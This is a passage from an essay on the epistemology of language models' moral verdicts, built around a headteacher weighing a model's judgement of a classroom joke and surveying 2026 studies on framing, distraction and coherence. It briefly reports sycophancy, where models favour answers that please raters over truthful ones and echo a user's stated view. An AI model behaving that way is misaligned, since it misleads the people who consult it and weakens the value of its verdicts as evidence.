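Automated judging adds another uncertainty. Suppose a philosopher requires an answer to explain that the boy can't object without making things worse for himself, and a model lists only "considers the boy's position". Whether these count as the same point depends on how strict the judge is. Zhu and Lazar accept that their similarity measures may miss moral differences between two sentences. GPT-5.4 was also one of the models tested, and it helped rewrite and match the criteria. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, say that using one model to grade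 another's moral sensitivity is like having students mark each other's homework, because we would first have to know that the grader was morally sensitive.

Zhu and Lazar's discussion mentions no benchmark scores for philosophers' own open answers, so we can't tell whether 70 per cent is better or worse than a philosopher would do. They concede that a list of criteria can't test whether a recommendation follows from the considerations that come before it. Their results make it doubtful that a low score shows a lack of moral knowledge. In the 100 cases with the most points unique to the philosophers, the lists from 11 models still contained more than twice as many unique points as the philosophers' lists. Most of the models' unique points concerned how to frame or carry out the analysis, but 47 were about humiliation or shame, compared with 4 of the philosophers' points.

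### Emotion and distraction

A model that can list the right considerations may still give a verdict that depends on something irrelevant. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, added emotions to descriptions of acts. For example, "Completely cutting my teenage daughter from the internet" became "Feeling relief, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet", and another version began with sadness instead. Seven models rated the acts from 1 (a clear violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable). On everyday conflicts from Reddit, Qwen3-8B's ratings changed the most, rising by 1.21 points on average with positive emotions and falling by 1.15 with negative ones. GPT-5.1's ratings rose by 0.12 and fell by 0.24.

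Saim and Jiang also used groups of four nearly identical claims, two of which an existing dataset labels reasonable and two unreasonable. For instance, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is your birthday, but not because you cheated on him. They gave all four claims the same emotion and counted how often the unreasonable pair then got the higher average rating.

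| Model | Order reversed, positive emotion | Order reversed, negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18% | 19% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 14% | 16% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3% | 4% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 3% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4% | 3% |

These reversals are easier to interpret than the philosophers' changes of mind about the trolley cases, because we know the correct order from the labels. The often-quoted figure of 20 per cent comes from one small model. The more capable models reversed the order far less often, and their rate of three or four per cent may not be much higher than one would find by asking for the same ratings twice.

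The changes on the 7-point scale are harder to assess, because a person's emotions sometimes matter morally. Remorse is a negative emotion, but it made the models rate acts as more acceptable, and many people would also think better of someone who regretted what he had done. Saim and Jiang say that humans do not show the models' systematic shifts, but they asked only four people. The average rating of those four rose from 3.82 to 4.02 with positive emotions and to 4.07 with negative ones. One person's ratings rose by 0.85 points with negative emotions, so people may differ from one another as much as they differ from models.

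In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), Shaw, Hahn and colleagues used 30 short stories unrelated to the case as distractions, ten of them negative, ten neutral and ten positive. According to Zhu and Lazar, such incidental emotional material could shift models' moral judgements by more than 30 per cent, even in cases with little ambiguity. If the head had told the model about his sick dog before asking about the joke, he would therefore have a reason to ask again in a new conversation.

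Kilov and colleagues used the same stories and got a much more encouraging result. They generated 1,000 moral cases, covering different moral concerns and settings from family life to public institutions. They then added a distraction to each case, which was either one of the stories, a set of irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history. Eight recent models listed the morally relevant features of each case with and without the distraction. The distractions often changed how many features a model listed, but the content of the lists stayed much the same.

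The two results are compatible because they measure different things. A teacher may notice the late laugh and the restless hands every day, yet condemn the joke only on a bad day. Similarly, a model can recognise the same features each time but weigh them differently. Lazar says that models "see right through the noise", which fairly describes their lists of features but not their verdicts.

Even the evidence about the lists has a gap. Kilov and colleagues measured similarity with a program that converts texts into numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program may miss a small change that matters morally, such as whether the boy agreed to the joke. The method can detect gross failures, since Lazar reports that a very weak model, with half a billion adjustable numbers, failed the test badly. The method also can't show whether a stable list is a good one. The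 schoolmaster, for example, would list "insolence" for every child from across the river, however much noise one added. To judge whether the lists are good, Kilov and colleagues rely on earlier comparisons with people.

### Context that might matter

Some changes of verdict are not obviously mistakes. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) took 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages, and wrote versions that made the benefits explicit, described the victims' suffering vividly, or turned strangers into the decision-maker's family. They tested 22 models from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba, including Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o-Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. They collected 60 answers for each version, varying the form of the question and the order of the options so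 that these could not explain the results.

Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, most by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that started out strict shifted about as much as lenient ones. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, the shifts were similar in size, but people responded most when family was involved (12 points) and least to explicit benefits (8 points), which had the largest effect on most models.

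We can't call these shifts errors without deciding which details matter morally. Many people think that one owes more to one's own child than to a stranger, and on that view a model's verdicts should reflect the difference. Mentioning screams, however, should not change a verdict if the original description already implied them. Sauter and Schirmer conclude more modestly that a model can agree with people about the basic cases and still respond differently to changes in them. Conversely, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B agreed with the survey on only 35 per cent of the basic cases, but its shifts followed people's fairly closely for two of the three kinds of change.

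Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that language models amplify human cognitive biases in moral decisions. If so, framing effects in models could be larger than those psychologists find in people. Amplification would also mean that something in the training or the questioning adds to the bias that models learn from human writing.

### Preferences that do not fit together

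Stability under distraction concerns one case at a time. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether a model's choices in different cases fit together. The school example can illustrate their method. The boy might receive any of seven apologies, each better than the last, from a muttered "sorry" in the corridor to a sincere apology in front of the class. A model has to choose between each apology and a fixed alternative, such as an extra football lesson for everyone. It may prefer football to all seven, none, or only the first few. But as the apology gets better, the model should never become less likely to choose it.

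Ajayi and colleagues built 100 such ladders with help from Claude Opus 4.6. They compared every rung with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each, which gave 3,000 sequences of seven win rates for each model. A model's score is the share of its sequences in which the win rate never falls from one rung to the next, so a higher score means more coherent preferences.

| Model | Immediate answers | After reasoning |
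|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Lazar reports that GLM 4.5 Base, which has had no post-training, scored 10 per cent, and that the best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent. When the models compared two rungs of the same ladder directly, they put them in the expected order about 97 per cent of the time, so the failures are not due to misranking the rungs. A model may rank the public apology above the private one and still choose the private apology over football more often than it chooses the public apology over football.

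Even a single small dip in win rate, from 50 to 48 per cent, counts as a failure, but a model that chose football every time would pass, because a win rate that stays at zero never falls. Ajayi and colleagues add other measures to identify the kinds of failure behind the scores. Their statements come from a general list of possible outcomes, not all of them moral, and people might not do very well on the same test. Still, the results count against an earlier claim by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues that models have coherent values which become more coherent as models get larger. The full GPT-5.4 did worse than the Mini version, both with and without reasoning.

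### Whether reasoning first makes a difference

The GPT-5.4 results also allow a direct comparison of immediate and reasoned answers. All three models scored higher with reasoning, by between 17 and 33 points, and the smallest model with reasoning scored higher than the largest without it. Ajayi and colleagues also changed the wording of the prompt when they switched reasoning on, so some of the gain may come from the wording.

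Sauter and Schirmer got a different result. They switched reasoning off in their main experiment, and switching it on as a check only marginally changed how far context shifted the verdicts. This may be because reasoning helps where a model can recognise a mistake. If a model writes down why the public apology is better, it has a reason to keep choosing it as often. But when the hostages become the user's family, writing that down may give the model what seems a good reason to break the rule, so its verdict still shifts.

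If this explanation is right, reasoning should reduce the reversals Saim and Jiang found, since it is unreasonable to expect dinner from a boyfriend after cheating on him, however relieved or sad anyone feels. The models would then differ from the philosophers, whose order effects were about as large when they had to stop and think. But the philosophers were judging moral dilemmas, while the models that gained so much from reasoning were mostly ranking better and worse versions of an outcome.

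## Whether a model's moral verdict justifies belief

Suppose the head describes the lesson to a language model and gets the verdict that the joke was wrong. Whether that verdict is justified for the model is a separate question from whether it gives the head a reason to believe that the joke was wrong, and the answers can differ. A thermometer, for example, can justify our beliefs without having any of its own.

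### What the verdict could justify for the model

According to phenomenal conservatism, a belief is justified by how things seem to the believer, so the theory applies to a model only if something can seem true to a model. Assigning a high probability to the word "wrong" is not obviously a seeming. If seemings are experiences, the theory applies only if the model has experiences, and nobody has settled whether it does. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* that Anthropic entertains the idea that Claude might have some kind of consciousness or moral status. Bell (2026) presumes in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* that current systems have no genuine mental states, but grants that we can't be certain and that some philosophers are more optimistic.

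One could instead define a seeming by what it does, for instance as a state that inclines a person or model to affirm a claim and persists despite arguments against that claim. A model might then have seemings without any experience. But this would make justification very easy to get. A model trained only on the writings of the schoolmaster's village would have some justification for its verdicts on the children from across the river, just as the schoolmaster does.

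On other theories of intuition, whether a model's verdict justifies belief depends on different facts about the model. On Audi's account, the model would have to understand a moral principle adequately, not just be able to state it. A model that judges well but feels nothing looks like a counterexample to the theory that moral knowledge depends on feeling. Lazar raises this possibility, but also the possibility that a model's moral verdicts depend on circuits that work like emotions, which could support the theory.

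Reliabilism does not require experience or feeling, but it is a theory about beliefs, so it does not apply to the model if Bell is right to presume that the model has none. Even if the model does have beliefs, the reliabilist needs to know how often its moral verdicts are true, and has no better way to check the model's verdicts than the teacher's.

### Witness, instrument or summary

The head can assess the model's verdict without first answering questions about the model's mind. He could treat the verdict like a colleague's testimony, an instrument reading or an opinion poll result, and each approach would require different evidence.

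Bell explains that most accounts of testimony require a witness to intend to communicate something, and current models probably have no intentions. Some philosophers therefore revise the concepts. Ori Freiman, for example, coined "AI-testimony" for outputs that resemble testimony. Bell thinks such revisions do little to answer the important questions about when to rely on these outputs. He recommends reasoning about a model as if it were a human witness, much as scientists study one system to learn about another, and checking that the model and the witness are alike in the ways that matter to the question.

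The head would want a human witness to know the facts, judge well and be sincere. The model has only the facts that he typed. It can't be sincere or insincere if it has no intentions, but its training may have an effect like insincerity. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes how models trained to match users' beliefs have come to favour answers that appeal to human raters over truthful ones, which researchers call sycophancy. If the head begins with "my colleague humiliated a boy today", he has already shown the model which verdict he would like.

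An instrument doesn't need intentions, but someone has to calibrate it. The head could test the model's judgements of shame against what pupils said afterwards. He can test its judgements of wrongness only on easy cases, as with the teacher's. He also needs the model to stay the same after he tests it, but its developer may replace it between terms. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review from MINT Lab, the research group Lazar leads, notes that updates do not consistently bring models' moral judgements closer to people's and sometimes move them further away.

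A model learns from what many people have written, so its verdict might also serve as a summary of their opinions. A good summary needs a fair sample and an accurate way of combining the answers. The MINT Lab review gives reason to doubt that models have either. It describes one comparison in which models trained in English emphasised personal autonomy, while models trained in Chinese put family and social cohesion first. In another study, on whom a driverless car should spare, GPT-4 had nearly absolute preferences where people had only moderate ones, so reading its answers as a summary of opinion would make a modest majority look nearly unanimous.

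Even with a perfect sample, there may be no coherent opinion to report. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) warns that combining many people's moral judgements can easily produce inconsistent results. For example, suppose three teachers agree that a joke is wrong if and only if it shames a pupil and the joker could have foreseen this. If one teacher thinks a particular joke meets both conditions, another thinks it meets only the first, and the third thinks it meets only the second, then a majority believes that each condition is met, but a majority also believes that the joke was not wrong.

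| | It shamed him | The joker could have foreseen it | It was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each teacher is consistent, but a majority accepts each condition while a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A model that reported the majority's answer to every question would contradict a rule that all three teachers accept.

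Railton objects to relying on opinion at all. In *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, he observes that average moral opinion was very different two or three hundred years ago, and that we think it has improved in some ways since. We could hardly think so if average opinion were the standard. He concludes that ethics in AI can't be reduced to "opinion sampling", because people use morality to criticise their opinions.

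Post-training complicates the summary further. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, argues that the company's judgements often enter the process early, through its choice of principles, prompts and labels. The head may think he is consulting public opinion when he is partly consulting a company, so Greene's question about who trained the learner also applies.

### How much agreement adds

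Suppose the teacher has already told the head that the joke was wrong, and the model gives the same verdict. How much more confident the head should be depends on whether the model would have given a different verdict if the teacher had been mistaken.

Suppose the head initially thinks the joke is as likely to be wrong as not. The teacher condemns 80 per cent of the jokes that are wrong and 20 per cent of those that are not, so her condemnation is four times as likely if the joke was wrong. It raises the odds that the joke was wrong to 4 to 1, a probability of 0.80. If the model is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of hers, its agreement multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94. But if the model merely copies her, it would have agreed whether she was right or wrong, so the probability stays at 0.80.

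For the cases in between, let c be the chance that the model copies her verdict rather than judging independently. The model agrees with her with probability c + 0.8(1 − c) if she is right and c + 0.2(1 − c) if she is wrong. Multiplying her odds of 4 to 1 by the ratio of the first probability to the second gives these results.

| Chance that the model copies | Probability that the joke was wrong, after agreement |
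|---|---|
| 0% | 0.94 |
| 25% | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.86 |
| 75% | 0.83 |
| 100% | 0.80 |

If the model copies the teacher's verdict a quarter of the time, its agreement adds about a third less than it otherwise would. Disagreement keeps its full value, because a model that was copying the teacher would never contradict her. If the model does contradict her, its verdict must be independent, and the head is back at even odds. When a model tends to flatter, its disagreement is therefore more informative than its agreement. The head can make copying less likely by describing the joke without mentioning what anyone thought of it. He could also describe it again in a new conversation, as if he were the colleague who made the joke.

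These precautions don't remove every kind of dependence, because the model learned from the writing of people much like the teacher. If most of those people assume that a child who laughs along is happy, the teacher and the model may both make that mistake, even if neither verdict influenced the other. The same calculation applies, with c as the chance that something they both learned determines both verdicts.

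Nobody has measured c for moral verdicts, but there is some evidence of how much models differ from one another. The MINT Lab review describes a 2025 study in which Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen gave seven models more than 10,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement between models ranged from −0.64 to 0.34, so these models were not copies of one another.

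However, much of the disagreement may have come from the models' fixed leanings towards blaming or clearing the writer. Llama 2 blamed the writer in 79.2 per cent of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared the writer in 86.9 per cent. If half the writers were at fault, Haiku must have cleared at least about 74 per cent of them, even if it cleared every innocent writer. Its approval could then raise the probability that a writer was innocent from 50 per cent to 58 per cent at most. Both models are old now, but the head can check a new one in the same way by finding out how often it condemns anything.

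No single model came close to the human consensus, but the seven together did, presumably because their opposite leanings cancelled out. The group is therefore a better summary of human opinion than any one model, but its agreement with the consensus doesn't show that the consensus is right.

Agreement among many models can be weak evidence. Suppose ten models, each 80 per cent accurate, all condemn the joke. If their mistakes were independent, the odds that the joke was wrong would be over a million to one. Now suppose that in one case in ten, something in their shared training text determines every model's verdict, and that this shared verdict is also right 80 per cent of the time. Unanimous condemnation then gives a probability of only 0.90 that the joke was wrong, which is lower than if just two equally accurate, independent judges had condemned it. Ten independent judges would all get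 a case right only about 11 per cent of the time, so when all ten models agree, there is a good chance that a common source explains it.

In this example, a split of eight to two would be far better evidence, because the two dissenting verdicts would show that no common source had settled the matter. In practice, though, a widely shared text may push every model in one direction without deciding the verdict for any of them. Lazar asks whether we would learn anything about the basis of moral concepts if differently trained models converged on similar representations of them. We might, but we would first have to rule out that they converged only because they were trained on the same texts.

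### Taking a model's word

If the model is accurate and independent enough, the head may come to know from its verdict that the joke was wrong. Like Hills's Eleanor, though, he would lack moral understanding. He couldn't tell the colleague what was wrong with the joke, and he would have to ask the model again about the next one.

People routinely defer in this way outside ethics. When a specialist tells the head that he has a hole in a heart valve, he believes it without understanding cardiology, and nobody thinks less of him. If deference is worse in ethics, something must explain the difference. Part of the explanation may be that we can identify good cardiologists by their results but have no comparable way to identify good moral judges. That is an objection to relying on an untested adviser, and it would no longer apply if the adviser could prove its accuracy.

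Another objection is that if the head apologises to the boy only because a model recommended it, he does the right thing but hardly shows that he cares what the boy went through. This is a fair criticism of someone who can't be bothered to think, but it is less fair if the head knows he tends to miss slights and asks for help because he doesn't want children to suffer for it. In that case, deferring to the model may show more concern for the boy than trusting his own judgement would.

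The best reason for treating a moral verdict differently from one about a heart valve is that it usually concerns another person, who is owed an explanation. Snoswell and colleagues take from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon the idea that people who disagree show each other respect by justifying themselves. If the head reprimands the colleague because "the program said it was wrong", the colleague has no reasons to respond to. On this view, deferring to the program is more acceptable when the head is deciding only how he himself should act, or when a child needs help at once, than when he is about to hold someone responsible.

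Bell describes a dispute over whether a person who consults an authority should add its judgement to his other reasons or let it replace them. Replacing them makes sense with the cardiologist, since the patient's hunches about his valve would only make his opinion worse. But the head would risk discarding information the model never had, such as how the boy looked at lunch.

He would do better to ask the model for considerations and check them himself. If one is that a boy may laugh to hide his shame, the head can talk to the boy and base his belief on what the boy tells him. *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024) similarly proposes that models could serve philosophers as interlocutors, monitors or respondents. It found the models of the time too servile, passive and incurious to be as helpful as other philosophers. Checking the considerations is essential because, as Lazar points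 out, current models can easily produce a justification for either side of a question.

### Acceptable answers and relevant reasons

Many people already find models' moral advice impressive. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Eyal Aharoni and colleagues compared a model's evaluations of wrongdoing with people's. The model's evaluations received higher ratings for quality, and their advantage was greater for acts that directly harmed someone than for breaches of convention. The researchers suggest that a harder test would use people trained in ethics. Thilo Hagendorff, a computer scientist, told Scientific American that models' moral reasoning is "way better than the moral reasoning of an average human".

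High ratings show that readers like an answer, and sycophantic training aims to produce answers that readers like. Julia Haas and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2026, therefore distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Joshua May, a co-author, told UAB Reporter (2026) that a model performs well if its outputs are morally appropriate, and is competent if those outputs are also based on morally relevant considerations. A model that condemns any joke mentioning a stammer is right about the colleague's joke, but it would also condemn a joke that the boy had written himself for the school show. Haas and colleagues think that evidence of competence is probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably when a great many people use it.

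A model's moral competence is hard to test because models have read the standard moral problems along with the published answers. Haas and colleagues therefore want new cases, and offer one in which artificial insemination makes a father his own half-brother. They also want researchers to vary both morally relevant and irrelevant details. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. The form of a question can also affect a model's answer more than it should. In one study they cite, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

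The explanations a model gives after a moral verdict are doubtful evidence of what produced it. The MINT Lab review reports a study of 640 versions of the trolley problem in which reasoning before the verdict appealed more to duties, while explanations afterwards appealed more to consequences. Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers on models' moral competence from 2020 to 2025. Fifty-two compared verdicts with a reference standard, and none tested whether a model's justifications were the basis of its verdicts.

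They propose to stop looking for right answers in most cases, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions. They would ask whether a model is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts stay within an acceptable range, it can support them with adequate reasons, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. People can cooperate with such an agent because they can predict how it will respond to reasons and take precautions against its mistakes.

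This standard is useful for choosing an adviser, but it doesn't settle what the head should believe. Two models could meet all four conditions and still contradict each other about the joke. If a model is reasonable, the head learns from its verdict that a reasonable person could condemn the joke, which he may already have known. Somebody also has to decide which verdicts are acceptable, and in the schoolmaster's village his contempt would easily qualify. Lazar himself worries that the standard may be too low for very powerful systems, since it would admit a libertarian who bases morality on selfish non-interference, a view Lazar considers unpleasant but reasonable.

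Lazar is nevertheless much more hopeful than May, who does not believe that any current system has moral competence. Lazar distinguishes local competence, which is reasoning well about one case, from global competence, which requires verdicts on many cases to fit together. He is increasingly confident that models have local competence, at least in recognising and understanding reasons, and he suspects that nothing fundamental prevents them from acquiring global competence. The MINT Lab review, which mostly covers older models, is more pessimistic and concludes that models have learned what defensible conclusions sound like without acquiring the processes that lead people to them.

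The disagreement is partly about which abilities count. Lazar's group has mostly tested whether models can identify the relevant features of a case and argue sensibly from them, whereas May wants to know whether a model's verdict depends on those features. The experiments with distracting stories suggest that a model can identify the features and argue sensibly from them even when its verdict doesn't depend on them.

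### Whether the teacher would pass

The teacher can't give her reasons either, so a standard that rules out the model might rule her out too. To be competent in May's sense, she must respond to what matters, but she needn't be able to say what it is. The head can test whether she does by varying the pupil's laugh and shame separately. She can pass without explaining anything, and a model could take the same test.

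She has more difficulty meeting the requirement that an agent be able to support its verdicts with adequate reasons. She fails it at the back of the classroom, though she may meet it by the evening. But Snoswell and colleagues want justifications largely because they let other people predict what an agent will do, and people who have worked with her for years can predict her reactions without hearing her justifications. If we excused her from giving reasons on those grounds, we would also have to excuse a model whose verdicts people had learned to predict equally well.

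Lazar considers the objection that his group holds models to a higher standard than people, who are seldom coherent. He replies that institutions that hold people to account, and the disapproval of those around them, help keep their incoherence in check. Parents can question the teacher, and she will have to face both the boy and the colleague tomorrow. Lazar adds that human limitations shouldn't limit what we aim for in machines.

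It may also take more tests to establish competence in a model than in a person. If the teacher judges ten new cases well, we can reasonably expect her to judge an eleventh well, because we know a good deal about how people generalise from experience and she has probably never seen the test. A model may have been trained on something very similar to the test, and it can fail in ways that no person would. These differences justify asking for more evidence about the model, but not requiring a different kind of competence.

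### Artificial intuitions

Philosophers have begun to consider whether a model's immediate responses could replace people's as evidence about philosophical cases. *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* defends what it calls non-predictive research, which treats a model's responses as potentially better than people's rather than as predictions of them. The model's responses could be better because people often misunderstand a case or react to something irrelevant in it.

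The paper tests the idea on free will, particularly cases in which earlier events determine everything that happens. Current models understood the cases better than human participants did, but were still highly sensitive to framing and question order. The paper concludes that artificial intuitions will need substantial technical improvements before they can be better alternatives to human ones.

Better comprehension is an advantage, because someone who misreads a case gives an intuition about a different case. But the model's response would still depend on philosophers' opinions, because the model was trained on much of what they have published about pushing a man off a footbridge. A philosopher who cites its response as new evidence may be counting her colleagues' opinions twice. She would learn more from its response to a case that nobody has written about.

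Rawls pointed out that a judgement can't fairly test the principles used to reach it. So if a developer has trained a model to revise its answers in the light of written principles, its later answers can't independently test those principles, even though they may come as quickly as the teacher's verdict.

### Intuition in Claude's constitution

Anthropic says in its constitution that it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent", able to handle real decisions, including under moral uncertainty and disagreement. It does not give Claude a moral theory to apply. In a passage quoted by the blogger rickmossart in *Hurtling Forward, Anthropic Views Ethics as an ‘Ongoing Inquiry’*, the company asks Claude to recognise that "our collective moral knowledge is still evolving". Claude should try to have calibrated uncertainty about ethical positions, being no more confident in any of them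 than the evidence warrants.

This approach lets moral intuitions count as evidence. If Claude is uncertain between utilitarianism and its rivals, the conviction that a surgeon must not kill one patient to save five can count against utilitarianism, whereas it could never overrule the theory if Claude had to apply utilitarianism. But the instruction to be uncertain does not determine how much a conviction should count, or whose convictions matter when people disagree.

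Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, says in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that a fusion of everyone's intuitions, designed to seem wise to everyone, is "way better than most alternatives" but won't be enough. He thinks both professional ethicists and ordinary people get things very wrong when a problem involves large numbers, economics or long-term strategy. Greene distrusts intuition about unfamiliar problems for a similar reason. Neither argument counts much against a verdict on a classroom joke, because people know such cases well.

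If the head asks two versions of Claude about the joke and both condemn it, the second verdict adds less evidence than an independent judge's would, because Anthropic trained both versions using much the same principles from its constitution.
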